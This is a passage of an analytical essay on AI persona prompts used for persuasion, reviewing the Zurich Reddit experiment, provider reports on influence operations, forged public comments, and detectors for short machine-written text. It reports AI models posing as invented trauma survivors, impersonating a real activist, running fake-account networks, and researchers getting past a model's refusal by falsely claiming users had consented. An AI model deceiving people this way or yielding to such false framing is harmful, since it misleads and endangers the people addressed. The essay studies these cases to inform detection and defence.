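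Willison raises the more basic problem that the models could invent personal stories, while most human commenters presumably stuck to their own lives. The high rates might therefore show that invented stories win more arguments, whether a person or a model writes them. To separate the effect of invention from the effect of the model, a study would need both models and people to argue the same points with and without an invented experience. The Zurich team did not vary this, and other researchers can't separate the effects using the existing data because the team withdrew the draft and the archive lacks the conditions.

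In the community-aligned condition, the model trained on the forum's most successful comments did about half as well as the other models. This is some evidence against the idea that blending in makes a comment persuasive. The model's style may have caused the result, but the choice of model could also explain it, because this condition used a single fine-tuned model and the comparison used a mix of three.

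A delta is also a limited measure of a changed mind. The poster awards it in public, in a forum where people go to have their views challenged, and nobody checked whether the new opinion lasted. It also doesn't measure the effect on silent readers, who are usually the main audience for a comment section.

### The disclosure and the response

The researchers wrote to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. On 26 April, they told users about what they called an "unauthorized experiment". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes much of their announcement.

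The university first replied that the project had yielded important insights, that the risks were minimal, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, though it had given the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that Reddit also said it would do more to verify that users are human.

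The researchers then decided not to publish. They apologised and promised never to use the dataset again, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

The researchers wrote in the draft that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But according to the university's account in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers*, the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. The university said the committee would be stricter in future and would coordinate with online communities before such experiments.

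### Consent and the researchers' defence

The main objection is that nobody had agreed to take part. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people in a study are providing a service, so researchers have to tell them about the risks even when these are low. The Zurich team also falsely told the model, in the prompt for profiling the posters, that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", presumably so that it would not refuse.

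The invented identities raise a separate objection. Someone who describes a sexual assault may take an answer more seriously from a fellow survivor or a trauma counsellor than from a stranger, and the survivor and counsellor in this experiment were both fictitious. According to a call to action in the AI Incident Database, the accounts also misrepresented the marginalised groups they impersonated. The moderators said that the researchers also moved towards personalised arguments without seeking another ethical review.

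Critics also worried about the forum itself. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They pointed out that users of r/ChangeMyView ask for arguments against their views, and that they had checked every comment. They said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. In their draft, they warn that malicious actors could use the same methods, so platforms need defences.

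The point about disclosure has some force, because a label on each comment would have changed what the experiment measured. But it doesn't explain why the researchers didn't ask the moderators, who could have agreed without alerting individual posters. The moderators say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. They might well have refused this study, but that is a poor reason for not asking. Some questions can also be studied openly. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) found that its bot widened the range of arguments even when people knew it was an AI, although this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

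The other defences are weaker. Posters who ask for counterarguments have not agreed to receive false testimony, and the check for harmful content let through a comment from an invented rape survivor. The moderators also mentioned that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on people who had not consented. Tests on a copy can't show how posters would react in a live argument, but the researchers could have used them to answer part of the question with much less harm to the forum.

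### Tailoring the message to the reader

The Zurich system tailored some messages to the reader and also let the speaker claim an identity. These two techniques are easy to confuse, but a persona prompt uses only the second.

Tailoring made little difference in the Zurich experiment. Tailored comments earned deltas on 18.0% of posts and untailored ones on 16.8%, a difference of about two deltas with about 160 posts in each group. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with tailoring lowering the success rate by up to 7 percentage points or raising it by up to 9.

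Larger controlled studies have also found that personalisation helps only slightly, if at all. In experiments led by Argyle (2025), a language model argued about political issues through a generic message, a message customised to the reader, or a conversation, using the same facts each time. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports that opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 points, and that neither customised messages nor conversations worked any better than the generic message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a much larger study with almost 77,000 participants and 19 models, found that personalisation mattered less than how developers had trained the model and what instructions it received.

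Jaidka and Ahmed, however, cite a randomised trial from 2024 in which people who debated a model given personal information about them changed their minds more than people who debated a human. The model's advantage shrank without that information.

The effects may be small partly because broad traits reveal little about what a person thinks on one issue, as Ahn and colleagues found with survey answers. Posters on r/ChangeMyView also spend several paragraphs explaining their opinion and their reasons for it, which even the generic model could read. Those paragraphs are probably a better guide to what might persuade a poster than a guess at their age.

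### What the speaker's identity adds

The simplest identity a model can claim is human. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some people believed their partner was another participant and others believed it was an AI. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many of them assumed that an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

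Other studies found no difference. In an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, labelling policy messages as the work of an AI or of a human expert did not affect how persuasive they were (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*). The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points under either label. This is compatible with a difference in conversations, because a reader can't argue back against a single message. But PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports no clear effect in conversations either. In a study of 955 people who discussed a doubtful belief with GPT-4o, the conversations weakened belief whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI.

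Passing as human did not make the model more persuasive in any of these experiments. But r/ChangeMyView forbids AI-generated comments, so the Zurich accounts had to look human to take part at all. For someone running fake accounts, a persona may therefore matter more for reaching readers than for persuading them.

A specific identity might still persuade people more than just seeming human. In a study of AI phone calls to about 4,300 Americans, male and female voices were about equally persuasive, according to a Russian newspaper report, Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026). But a voice's gender gives a speaker much less authority than a claim to have survived the thing under discussion. None of these experiments compared an argument from an invented survivor with the same argument from a speaker with no stated identity, so they can't settle Willison's question about the Reddit results.

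The information in an argument seems to matter a great deal to how well it persuades. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations with an AI about conspiracy theories. Neither telling people that the AI would try to persuade them nor halving the length of its replies detectably weakened its persuasive effect. The effect fell sharply only when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

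Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Over nearly 19,000 conversations, AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, and nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising money for charity. The advantage came mainly from supplying more information faster. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

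The information in the comments could also explain part of the models' success in the Zurich experiment. Jaidka and Ahmed found that three-quarters of the comments cited outside sources such as laws or research, and the typical comment was 226 words long. The invented witnesses may have helped, but their stories usually came with a detailed argument.

### Hiding the speaker and hiding the aim

The Zurich accounts hid that an AI was writing their comments, but their aim to persuade was no secret, because users of r/ChangeMyView expect others to try to change their views. A chatbot can disclose that it is an AI and still conceal that it is trying to influence the user.

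Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared covert and open persuasion in a study of 3,160 people. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. A third used only the ordinary chatbot. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. In standard deviations, a unit based on how widely opinions vary, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36, about a tenfold difference on that scale.

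The covert chatbot had to wait for people to raise the subject, while the open conversation was about nothing else, so the two groups probably heard very different amounts of argument. The result is therefore better evidence about how the opportunity to argue affects persuasion, and does not show that an argument loses force when its purpose is hidden. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects in studies have not shown up in the real world.

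Fake comments can reach people more easily than one-to-one conversations can, because readers see them without agreeing to a conversation. But most comments are much shorter than the ones in the Zurich experiment. A ten-word comment can express an opinion or claim an experience, but it has almost no room for the facts that made the models persuasive in these studies. Many short comments might still affect readers by making an opinion look popular, but neither the deltas nor the studies of one-to-one conversations measured that kind of influence.

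## Documented misuse: fake commenters and impersonated people

The Zurich researchers posted as invented people for a study they meant to publish, but others do so for governments or paying clients. Much of what outsiders know about these operators comes from the companies whose models they used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook. The operator used Claude, Anthropic's model, to give each account a consistent persona with its own political leaning. The service promoted different political messages for different clients, all outside the United States.

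Claude also wrote comments in the appropriate languages, but the operator's most novel use of the model was to decide whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post, based on what the client wanted. An account that sometimes only likes a post looks more like a real user than one that comments on every post.

The fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, but this figure doesn't measure how many people replied or changed their minds. Nothing the operation posted went viral, but the operator was promoting moderate political views over a long period and wasn't trying to go viral. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but could not confirm a link.

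### Commenters made to order

In later cases, operators ordered comments in bulk. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a group of users in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere who had ChatGPT write comments in Argentinian Spanish. The comments defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader whom police had arrested in Argentina, or attacked the Argentinian legal system. Most appeared under the names of invented readers, below articles that the operation had produced for invented news outlets. The main exception was Rolling Stone Argentina, which had published an unflattering article about Rudnev. Fake accounts complained about the article under the magazine's Facebook and Instagram posts about music. One set of instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day.

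Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a similar operation in Kenya. A single operator had Claude produce batches of exactly 50 tweets meant to look like spontaneous public opinion. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart. The same template was used to advertise shops. The operator had already chosen the messages and often supplied draft tweets, so Claude mainly wrote more of them and made them seem to come from many different people.

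OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The first probably belonged to staff at a private technology company working for provincial governments. They posed as Americans of various backgrounds and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They also wrote to a YouTuber while posing as Chinese immigrants, workers, students and mothers living in the United States, hoping to get a former Chinese police officer to talk about failures of US policy. ChatGPT wrote the comments about electricity but refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li.

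The second group criticised US tariffs and technology policy. It was linked to X accounts that falsely claimed hackers had obtained their ChatGPT data. OpenAI was therefore reporting on a campaign against itself, and it also has a commercial interest in the argument about data centres. OpenAI acknowledged that the operators were exploiting concerns real Americans already had. Most of the posts it found had little or no engagement.

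In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described operators who used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Some of their accounts had the institute's name and logo, while others appeared to belong to ordinary people and mostly shared its articles. The operators told ChatGPT to remove any sign that a Russian speaker was involved. But the institute's website, which they produced without ChatGPT, called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light.

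### How far the campaigns spread

Both companies rate reach on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. Its six categories measure how far content travels beyond the accounts that started it. Category One content stays within one community on one platform. Category Two content typically appears on several platforms but does not spread beyond the operation's own accounts. Category Three requires some sign that the content reached real audiences or several communities on several platforms, and Category Four requires mainstream media to pick it up. The highest categories require even wider attention or an effect on policy.

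The companies rated these cases themselves. Anthropic did not rate the April 2025 operation.

| Operation | Fake commenters or outlets | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political tweets | Ordinary citizens, in batches of 50 tweets | One |
| Complaints about US data centres | Americans of various backgrounds | One |
| French advertising agency | About 70 news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts | Two |
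| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 accounts on X | Two |
| International Burke Institute | Experts and ordinary readers | Low end of Three |
| Comments about Rudnev | Argentinian readers and news outlets | Low end of Four |

Having more accounts did not mean reaching more people. According to Anthropic, the French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few real people seem to have engaged with them. A Turkish technology company ran the Malaysian platform and sold access to customers, who could choose how many artificial views a politician's account received. One request was for a million. Anthropic could not verify the millions of views and likes recorded on the platform's own dashboards.

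The Rudnev operation has the highest rating in the table, Category Four, although its typical Facebook post got fewer than ten reactions. It got this rating because regional news sites in Argentina published some of its articles, and OpenAI could not establish how the sites came to accept them. A high rating can therefore depend on a few items that spread further than the rest. The ratings measure only how far content spread, so a campaign that seriously harms a few people can have a low rating.

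### Copying a real person

One operation, which Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition movement in exile, used history-based prompting to impersonate a real activist. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to copy his writing style, told it in Persian that it was now him, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise an AI was involved.

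The operators also sent a made-up news headline to more than 30 of the contacts at once. They analysed about 52,000 messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Someone who would never discuss politics with a stranger might do so with a friend, and a record of that conversation could endanger them. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two.

The case doesn't show how good the imitation was. Unlike the judges in the *IMPersona* tests, the activist's contacts had no warning that they might be talking to an AI, and the messages came from what looked like his account.

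Impersonating someone does not always require copying their style. A ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement described creating dozens of accounts that resembled the account of Hui Bo, a government critic, so that people searching for him would find the fakes. OpenAI found several X accounts with his name and profile picture, and five similar Bluesky accounts, all created on the same day. The user said the aim on Bluesky was to take the names of leading dissidents before they joined. The content that OpenAI linked to this campaign did not appear to come from its models.

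Criminals use real people's names for fraud. Scammers probably based in Cambodia posed as lawyers, some invented and some real, and offered for an upfront fee to recover money that their targets had lost to other scams. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate their messages, sometimes instructing it to sound American or write like a lawyer. When the lawyer was real, the scam combined a generic persona with a real person's name. The FBI has warned that the scam targets vulnerable people, especially the elderly. The scammers' messages suggest that some victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this.

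The Burke Institute published other people's work under the names of real academics. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. In one case, the site attributed a think tank's article on migration to an Australian professor of food science and showed her photograph beside it. She had apparently never written about migration, but her title might have led readers who trusted academics to trust the article. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* describes this infrastructure as more remarkable than the operation's reach.

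### Comments sent to officials in other people's names

Someone trying to influence a public consultation needs to reach only the officials who decide. In June 2025, the board of the Los Angeles area's air-quality agency was considering fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. More than 20,000 emails opposing the plan arrived through CiviClick, a company that calls its product an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. Government Technology reprinted the Los Angeles Times investigation as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

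The agency's staff became suspicious and contacted 172 of the supposed senders, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*. Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. Even if those five were typical, anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the comments could have been unauthorised. The messages themselves also looked suspicious. Several came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, and one thanked the agency's chief executive for opposing a rule that his own staff had written.

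The board rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5. People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, because the agency normally receives only a handful of comments on an item. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the plan, and a federal prosecutor threatened legal action, so it might have failed anyway. The consultant who ran the campaign said it had made it easy for residents to express their own concerns.

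The headline on the reprint overstates the evidence, because the reporters could not establish how the campaign used AI. That matters less than whether the residents consented. A message that a resident agreed to send still expresses the resident's opinion when software chose the wording, but any comment, whether written by a person or by software, is a forgery if the sender took the name from a database without asking.

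Similar complaints have come from the Bay Area and North Carolina. Entangled Text's *AI software sent 85 fake letters opposing a California gas* (2026) summarises a San Francisco Chronicle investigation into 85 form letters that an AI software company sent to the Bay Area's air-quality agency. Ten of the people named on the letters told the newspaper they had not authorised them. According to Canary Media, two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails sent in the names of constituents, who turned out not to have sent them. The Sierra Club, which supported the rejected rules, reports in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) that California lawmakers have asked the state's attorney general to investigate the Los Angeles case.

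None of these reports shows that anyone tried to imitate how the named people write. The officials had never heard of most of them, so using their names was enough. People also forged comments before today's language models existed. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) describes how firms working for US telecoms companies sent the communications regulator comments in the names of fake and dead people. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that found dead people's names among nearly 12,000 comments supporting a change to retirement savings. The report does not establish that AI wrote the comments.

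A persona prompt could make such forgeries harder to notice. An official can easily recognise thousands of copies of the same letter and treat them as one organised campaign. If a model wrote each letter as a different person, such as a retired driver, a nurse or a landlord, the letters could look like thousands of separate opinions.

Officials can make fake comments less effective by giving less weight to how many comments they receive. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that US federal agencies have no legal duty to consider the number of comments, only the arguments in them. Both used to handle public comments for the federal government. This is a good defence for technical rules, but elected officials also want to know how many people object. If they stop believing the numbers, genuine objectors lose influence too. In Planning Magazine, Dylan Plummer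 of the Sierra Club warns that AI comments will make all comments less credible.

### The GoLaxy documents

The most ambitious plans for personas appear in documents leaked from GoLaxy, a data and AI company in Beijing. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University revealed the 399 pages in a New York Times essay in August 2025, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025). According to the essay, GoLaxy's software collects people's social media posts to build psychological profiles, and AI personas then tailor their conversations to each person's values and weaknesses. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) adds that the personas can mimic real people.

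The plan also covered the personas that would talk to the people in these profiles. According to an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, summarised in The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), GoLaxy planned to simulate the preferences, thinking and language of its target audiences and use the results to create at least 100 virtual personas. The personas would speak Mandarin, English and Hoklo, which many people in Taiwan speak, and follow ten scripted scenarios.

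In The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Goldstein compares this with work from a decade earlier, when 10 or 20 facts about a group of people seemed enough. But the experiments on tailored messages give little reason to think that profiling each reader in detail would make the personas much more persuasive.

Goldstein and Benson conclude that AI propaganda of this kind is already in use. The documents are better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to do than of what it achieved. They contain no examples of the conversations. Some pages seem to be a pitch to senior officials at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose computing institute founded the company, so GoLaxy may have had reason to exaggerate. Doublethink Lab found only four social media accounts that it could confidently attribute to GoLaxy.

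GoLaxy denies building a bot network or tools for profiling individuals, and denies supporting operations in Hong Kong or Taiwan. The Record reported that pages, including a section on the company's government relationships, began to disappear from GoLaxy's website after The New York Times asked for comment. Goldstein and Benson have since published the archive in *The GoLaxy Documents* so that others can examine it.

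### Whether writing or reach is the bottleneck

Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that AI personas could soon work together with little human help. Each would keep a stable identity and memory, join real communities and adapt to replies. Together they could make an unusual opinion look widely held. The April 2025 operation already had some of these features, since its personas persisted and a model chose their actions.

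Sceptics reply that propagandists have always been able to produce text and that the hard part is getting people to see it. One batch of tweets from the February report supports this view. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them posted by different accounts. The most viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 from an account with 827.

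The larger account had about 700 times as many followers, and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. Followers probably explain most of the difference in views, as OpenAI concluded, but the tweets were also worded differently. The GoLaxy documents describe a related bottleneck, which is creating large numbers of convincing accounts without platforms noticing.

Running the accounts still takes people. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. The model was more capable than earlier ones but still needed substantial human direction and could not manage a network of personas effectively on its own. The fully trained model refused the tasks, so these results presumably come from a version without safety training. Newer models may need less human direction.

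Comments partly avoid the problem of reach, because a popular post's readers can also see the comments under it. The accounts that attacked Rolling Stone Argentina therefore did not need their own followers. The engagement figures in these reports are also a poor measure of how many people read such comments, since most readers neither like nor answer them.

Most known campaigns on social media drew little response from real people, which fits Tadepalli's doubts about AI persuasion outside experiments. Those doubts are less convincing for public consultations and private chats, because a few thousand emails can matter to a board of 13 people, and an impersonator on Telegram may be targeting only one contact.

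### What the company reports leave out

The reports cover only people whom a company caught using its own models. Anthropic chose its September 2026 cases because they were notable and novel, so they can't show how common this kind of misuse is. The operations reached so few people partly because Anthropic stopped some of them before they could build an audience.

The company running a chatbot sees the prompts but usually can't follow the text after it leaves the chatbot. Investigators have to search public sites for matching posts, and platforms may already have removed many of them. The remaining evidence often comes from the operators' own reports to managers or clients, who expect to hear about success. Even these reports can show little engagement. One Chinese unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) received over 300 shares or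 comments.

Refusals don't necessarily stop an operation. In October 2025, the ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The posts OpenAI found had almost no engagement, although the user reported that platforms had removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

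The user's reports described 300 people doing such work in one province. They also described experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese open-weight models that the unit ran on its own computers. The developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use it on their own computers or ban them from using it. OpenAI learned about this unit's work because the user asked ChatGPT to improve the wording of the reports.

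## Detecting imitation, and the rules that apply to it

A platform receives the comment but never sees the prompt, unlike the company that runs the chatbot. The platform can run a detector, software that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written. But detectors work best on essays and articles, and most comments are a sentence or two.

### Why short comments are hard to judge

Detectors collect evidence token by token. Many start from the probability that a language model gives each token, because machine-written text tends to use high-probability tokens. People write predictable words too, so one such word is almost no evidence, but the same tendency over several hundred words is much stronger.

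Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out what this does to a detector's threshold, the score above which it labels a text as machine-written. Suppose a developer chooses a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts of n₀ tokens. For human texts of n tokens, the share becomes:

false flags = 1 − Φ(2.33 × √(n / n₀))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below the point x standard deviations above its average, and 2.33 is the value that gives 1% when n equals n₀. If the developer used 200-token texts, the share of 50-token human comments that cross the threshold is 1 − Φ(1.16), or about 12%. The share is higher because a short text's score averages fewer numbers and so varies more by chance.

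The formula assumes that human texts get the same average score at every length. This was true of Binoculars, a detector that compares the scores that two related language models give a text. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of 200-token human texts, it flagged 29% of 10-token ones. Two simpler detectors gave short human texts lower scores on average, so they flagged less than 2% of them.

Janga and Zhan then set a separate threshold for each length, which kept false flags at about 5%. The table shows how much machine-written text the detectors caught.

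| Length in tokens | Caught by Binoculars | Caught by a simple probability score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 36.3% |

Janga and Zhan estimate that the simple score would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80%. Halving the average difference between human and machine tokens quadruples the length needed, so that length grows quickly as models improve. They propose that a detector should not classify texts at lengths where it catches too little. If the requirement were 80%, none of their detectors would classify texts at any length they tested.

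### Training-free and trained detectors

Binoculars uses existing language models without training on labelled examples, so in principle it can work on text from any model. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tested it on machine-written Reddit comments and found that its accuracy varied widely depending on which model wrote them. The study measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Binoculars reached 0.94 on comments by GPT-4o and 0.85 on those by Claude Sonnet 4, but only 0.70 on those by GLM-5.2, a newer open-weight model.

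A trained detector learns from labelled examples, as the classifier in Pagan and colleagues' computational Turing test did. It can pick up clues that no one thought to list, which helps when there is little text. In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025), every detector tested did worse on shorter versions of student essays, but a trained one based on the language model RoBERTa declined least and performed best below 50 words.

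Researchers who estimate how much of Reddit is machine-written often exclude short texts. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) analyzed only longer comments, which averaged 387 tokens, and used a high threshold to limit false flags. Its estimates therefore can't be applied to one-line comments.

### Training a detector on imitations

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues trained detectors on the output of persona prompts. They collected messages by 6,326 users of 36 Reddit and Telegram communities, in 17 languages. For each user, a model wrote a short persona from up to ten old conversations. Two open-weight models, with 8 billion and 235 billion parameters, then wrote a message at the point in a thread where the user had posted. They did this with and without five similar threads from the user's history. This produced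 263,594 pairs of real and imitated messages.

The researchers tested the detectors on imitations of users who were not in the training data. They also used Fox8-23, a dataset of real Twitter accounts that includes AI-run bots. The table gives AUC.

| Detector | Imitations, single messages | Real bots, single messages | Real bots, whole accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSM-Det, trained on other data | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
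| GECScore, training-free | 0.646 | 0.593 | 0.811 |
| Binoculars, training-free | 0.665 | 0.550 | 0.688 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, training-free | 0.681 | 0.543 | 0.672 |
| Classifier trained on MultiSocial, a dataset of rephrased posts | 0.700 | 0.582 | 0.744 |
| mBERT, trained on the imitations | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.989 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on the imitations | 0.969 | 0.714 | 0.972 |

Training detectors on imitations made a large difference even for messages of up to 50 characters. XLM-RoBERTa, which had this training, scored 0.92, while Binoculars, which did not, scored 0.62. The trained detectors did well in every language except Chinese, where XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.73.

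The fall from 0.97 to about 0.72 on real bots probably occurred because the test imitations came from the same two models and prompts as the training imitations, so a detector could do well by learning patterns in those models' writing. The Twitter bots were on a different platform, and their operators had used other software. Scores fell even further for the detectors trained on other data. OSM-Det went from 0.999 on the kind of text it was trained on to 0.620 on the real bots, and the MultiSocial classifier went from 0.974 to 0.582. A trained detector's high score is therefore mainly evidence of how well it works on text like its training data.

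The labels may also explain part of the drop. Fox8-23 labels accounts as bots, not individual messages as machine-written. If a bot account also posted text that no model wrote, even a perfect detector would be scored as missing it.

### Judging accounts instead of messages

Platforms usually need to judge an account, so Trokhymovych and colleagues also averaged the scores of each user's messages. Averaging helps because a detector's errors on single messages partly cancel out. If scores follow bell curves of equal width and the errors are independent, then:

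AUC for n messages = Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(AUC for one message))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and Φ⁻¹(0.72) is 0.58. For 20 messages, the formula gives Φ(4.47 × 0.58), or above 0.99. The mBERT detector reached about 0.97 with 20 messages per account. Some shortfall is expected because one person's messages resemble each other, so a detector that misclassifies one is likely to misclassify others.

These results probably overstate how well the detector would perform against current bots. The bots in Fox8-23 are several years old, and researchers found them through posts that revealed they were bots. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that detectors may struggle with more advanced bots, and they expect to have to retrain detectors as models improve, because the larger model's imitations in their own data were harder to detect than the smaller one's. Averaging also can't help with a new account that has only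 one comment.

### When most flagged accounts are human

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags if few accounts are machine-run. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 accounts, of which 1% are machine-run, with a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of humans:

correct flags = 90% × 100 = 90

false flags = 5% × 9,900 = 495

Only 90 of the 585 flagged accounts, or 15%, are machine-run. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises wherever machine-run accounts are rare. If 20% of the accounts were machine-run, the same detector would correctly flag 1,800 accounts and wrongly flag 400. The detector could therefore be useful in a thread that moderators already suspect but harmful if used across a whole platform.

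The result is much worse with less text. If each of the original 10,000 accounts had posted one 50-token comment, a detector with Binoculars' catch rate would find about 22 of the 100 machine-run accounts and still wrongly flag 495 people.

Detectors can wrongly flag some kinds of human writing much more often than others. In Janga and Zhan's tests, one threshold for 50-token texts wrongly flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages. Janga and Zhan also cite earlier findings that detectors flag non-native English writers and short human texts in Kazakh, though they tested neither group. People writing in a second language may rely on common phrases, which language models also assign high probability to. When people use a model to translate or tidy their own comments, a detector can be right that a model produced the words, but a moderator would be wrong to conclude that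 no real person holds the opinion.

An accused person can do little to prove that they wrote a ten-word comment. Janga and Zhan recommend against making decisions about individuals based on a short-text detector alone, and Trokhymovych and colleagues rule out automatic bans based on theirs. They ask for human review, but people do little better than chance on single comments, so a reviewer needs other evidence.

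### Signals beyond the text

Older bot detectors looked at how accounts behave, such as how often and how regularly they post and whom they connect with. Trokhymovych and colleagues cite evidence that these methods now miss sophisticated bots that use language models. They still think combining behaviour with text would improve detection, but they tested only text. Outside researchers also find it increasingly hard to get the data they need from platforms.

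Accounts that work together can leave traces that no single comment would. For example, the five fake Bluesky accounts in Hui Bo's name were all created on the same day. A moderator could notice this without judging how any of them wrote. But members of a residents' group may also sign up and comment on the same evening, so this evidence needs checking too. Finding the few accounts that act together also requires a platform to record when everyone posts, and often which devices and connections they use. Those records could expose people who use a pseudonym for good reasons.

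Proof of personhood instead checks that a human controls the account. After the Zurich experiment, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that the site would need to know whether users were human but never wanted to know their names, according to Social Media Today. Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026) reports that the methods Reddit has since chosen include passkeys (login credentials stored on a device), Apple's Face ID and Sam Altman's World ID. *Reddit tightens verification for fishy accounts as bot problem spreads* (2026) quotes the site's co-founder Alexis Ohanian, who agreed that something had to be done about bots but did not know how to "sell face-scanning to Redditors".

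This kind of check does less harm than a ban when a detector is wrong. In the example above, 495 people would have to unlock a phone instead of losing their accounts. But the check shows only that a person is present, and that person may still be posting a model's words under an invented biography.

### What model providers can do

Model providers can refuse requests and ban users, but they can't treat every persona prompt as misuse, because researchers and designers write the same kind of prompt. The rest of the request often makes the purpose clearer, such as the instruction in one OpenAI case that each fake account should post 20 times a day. Refusals and bans work only on the provider's own service, so ChatGPT's refusal did not stop the campaign against Sanae Takaichi.

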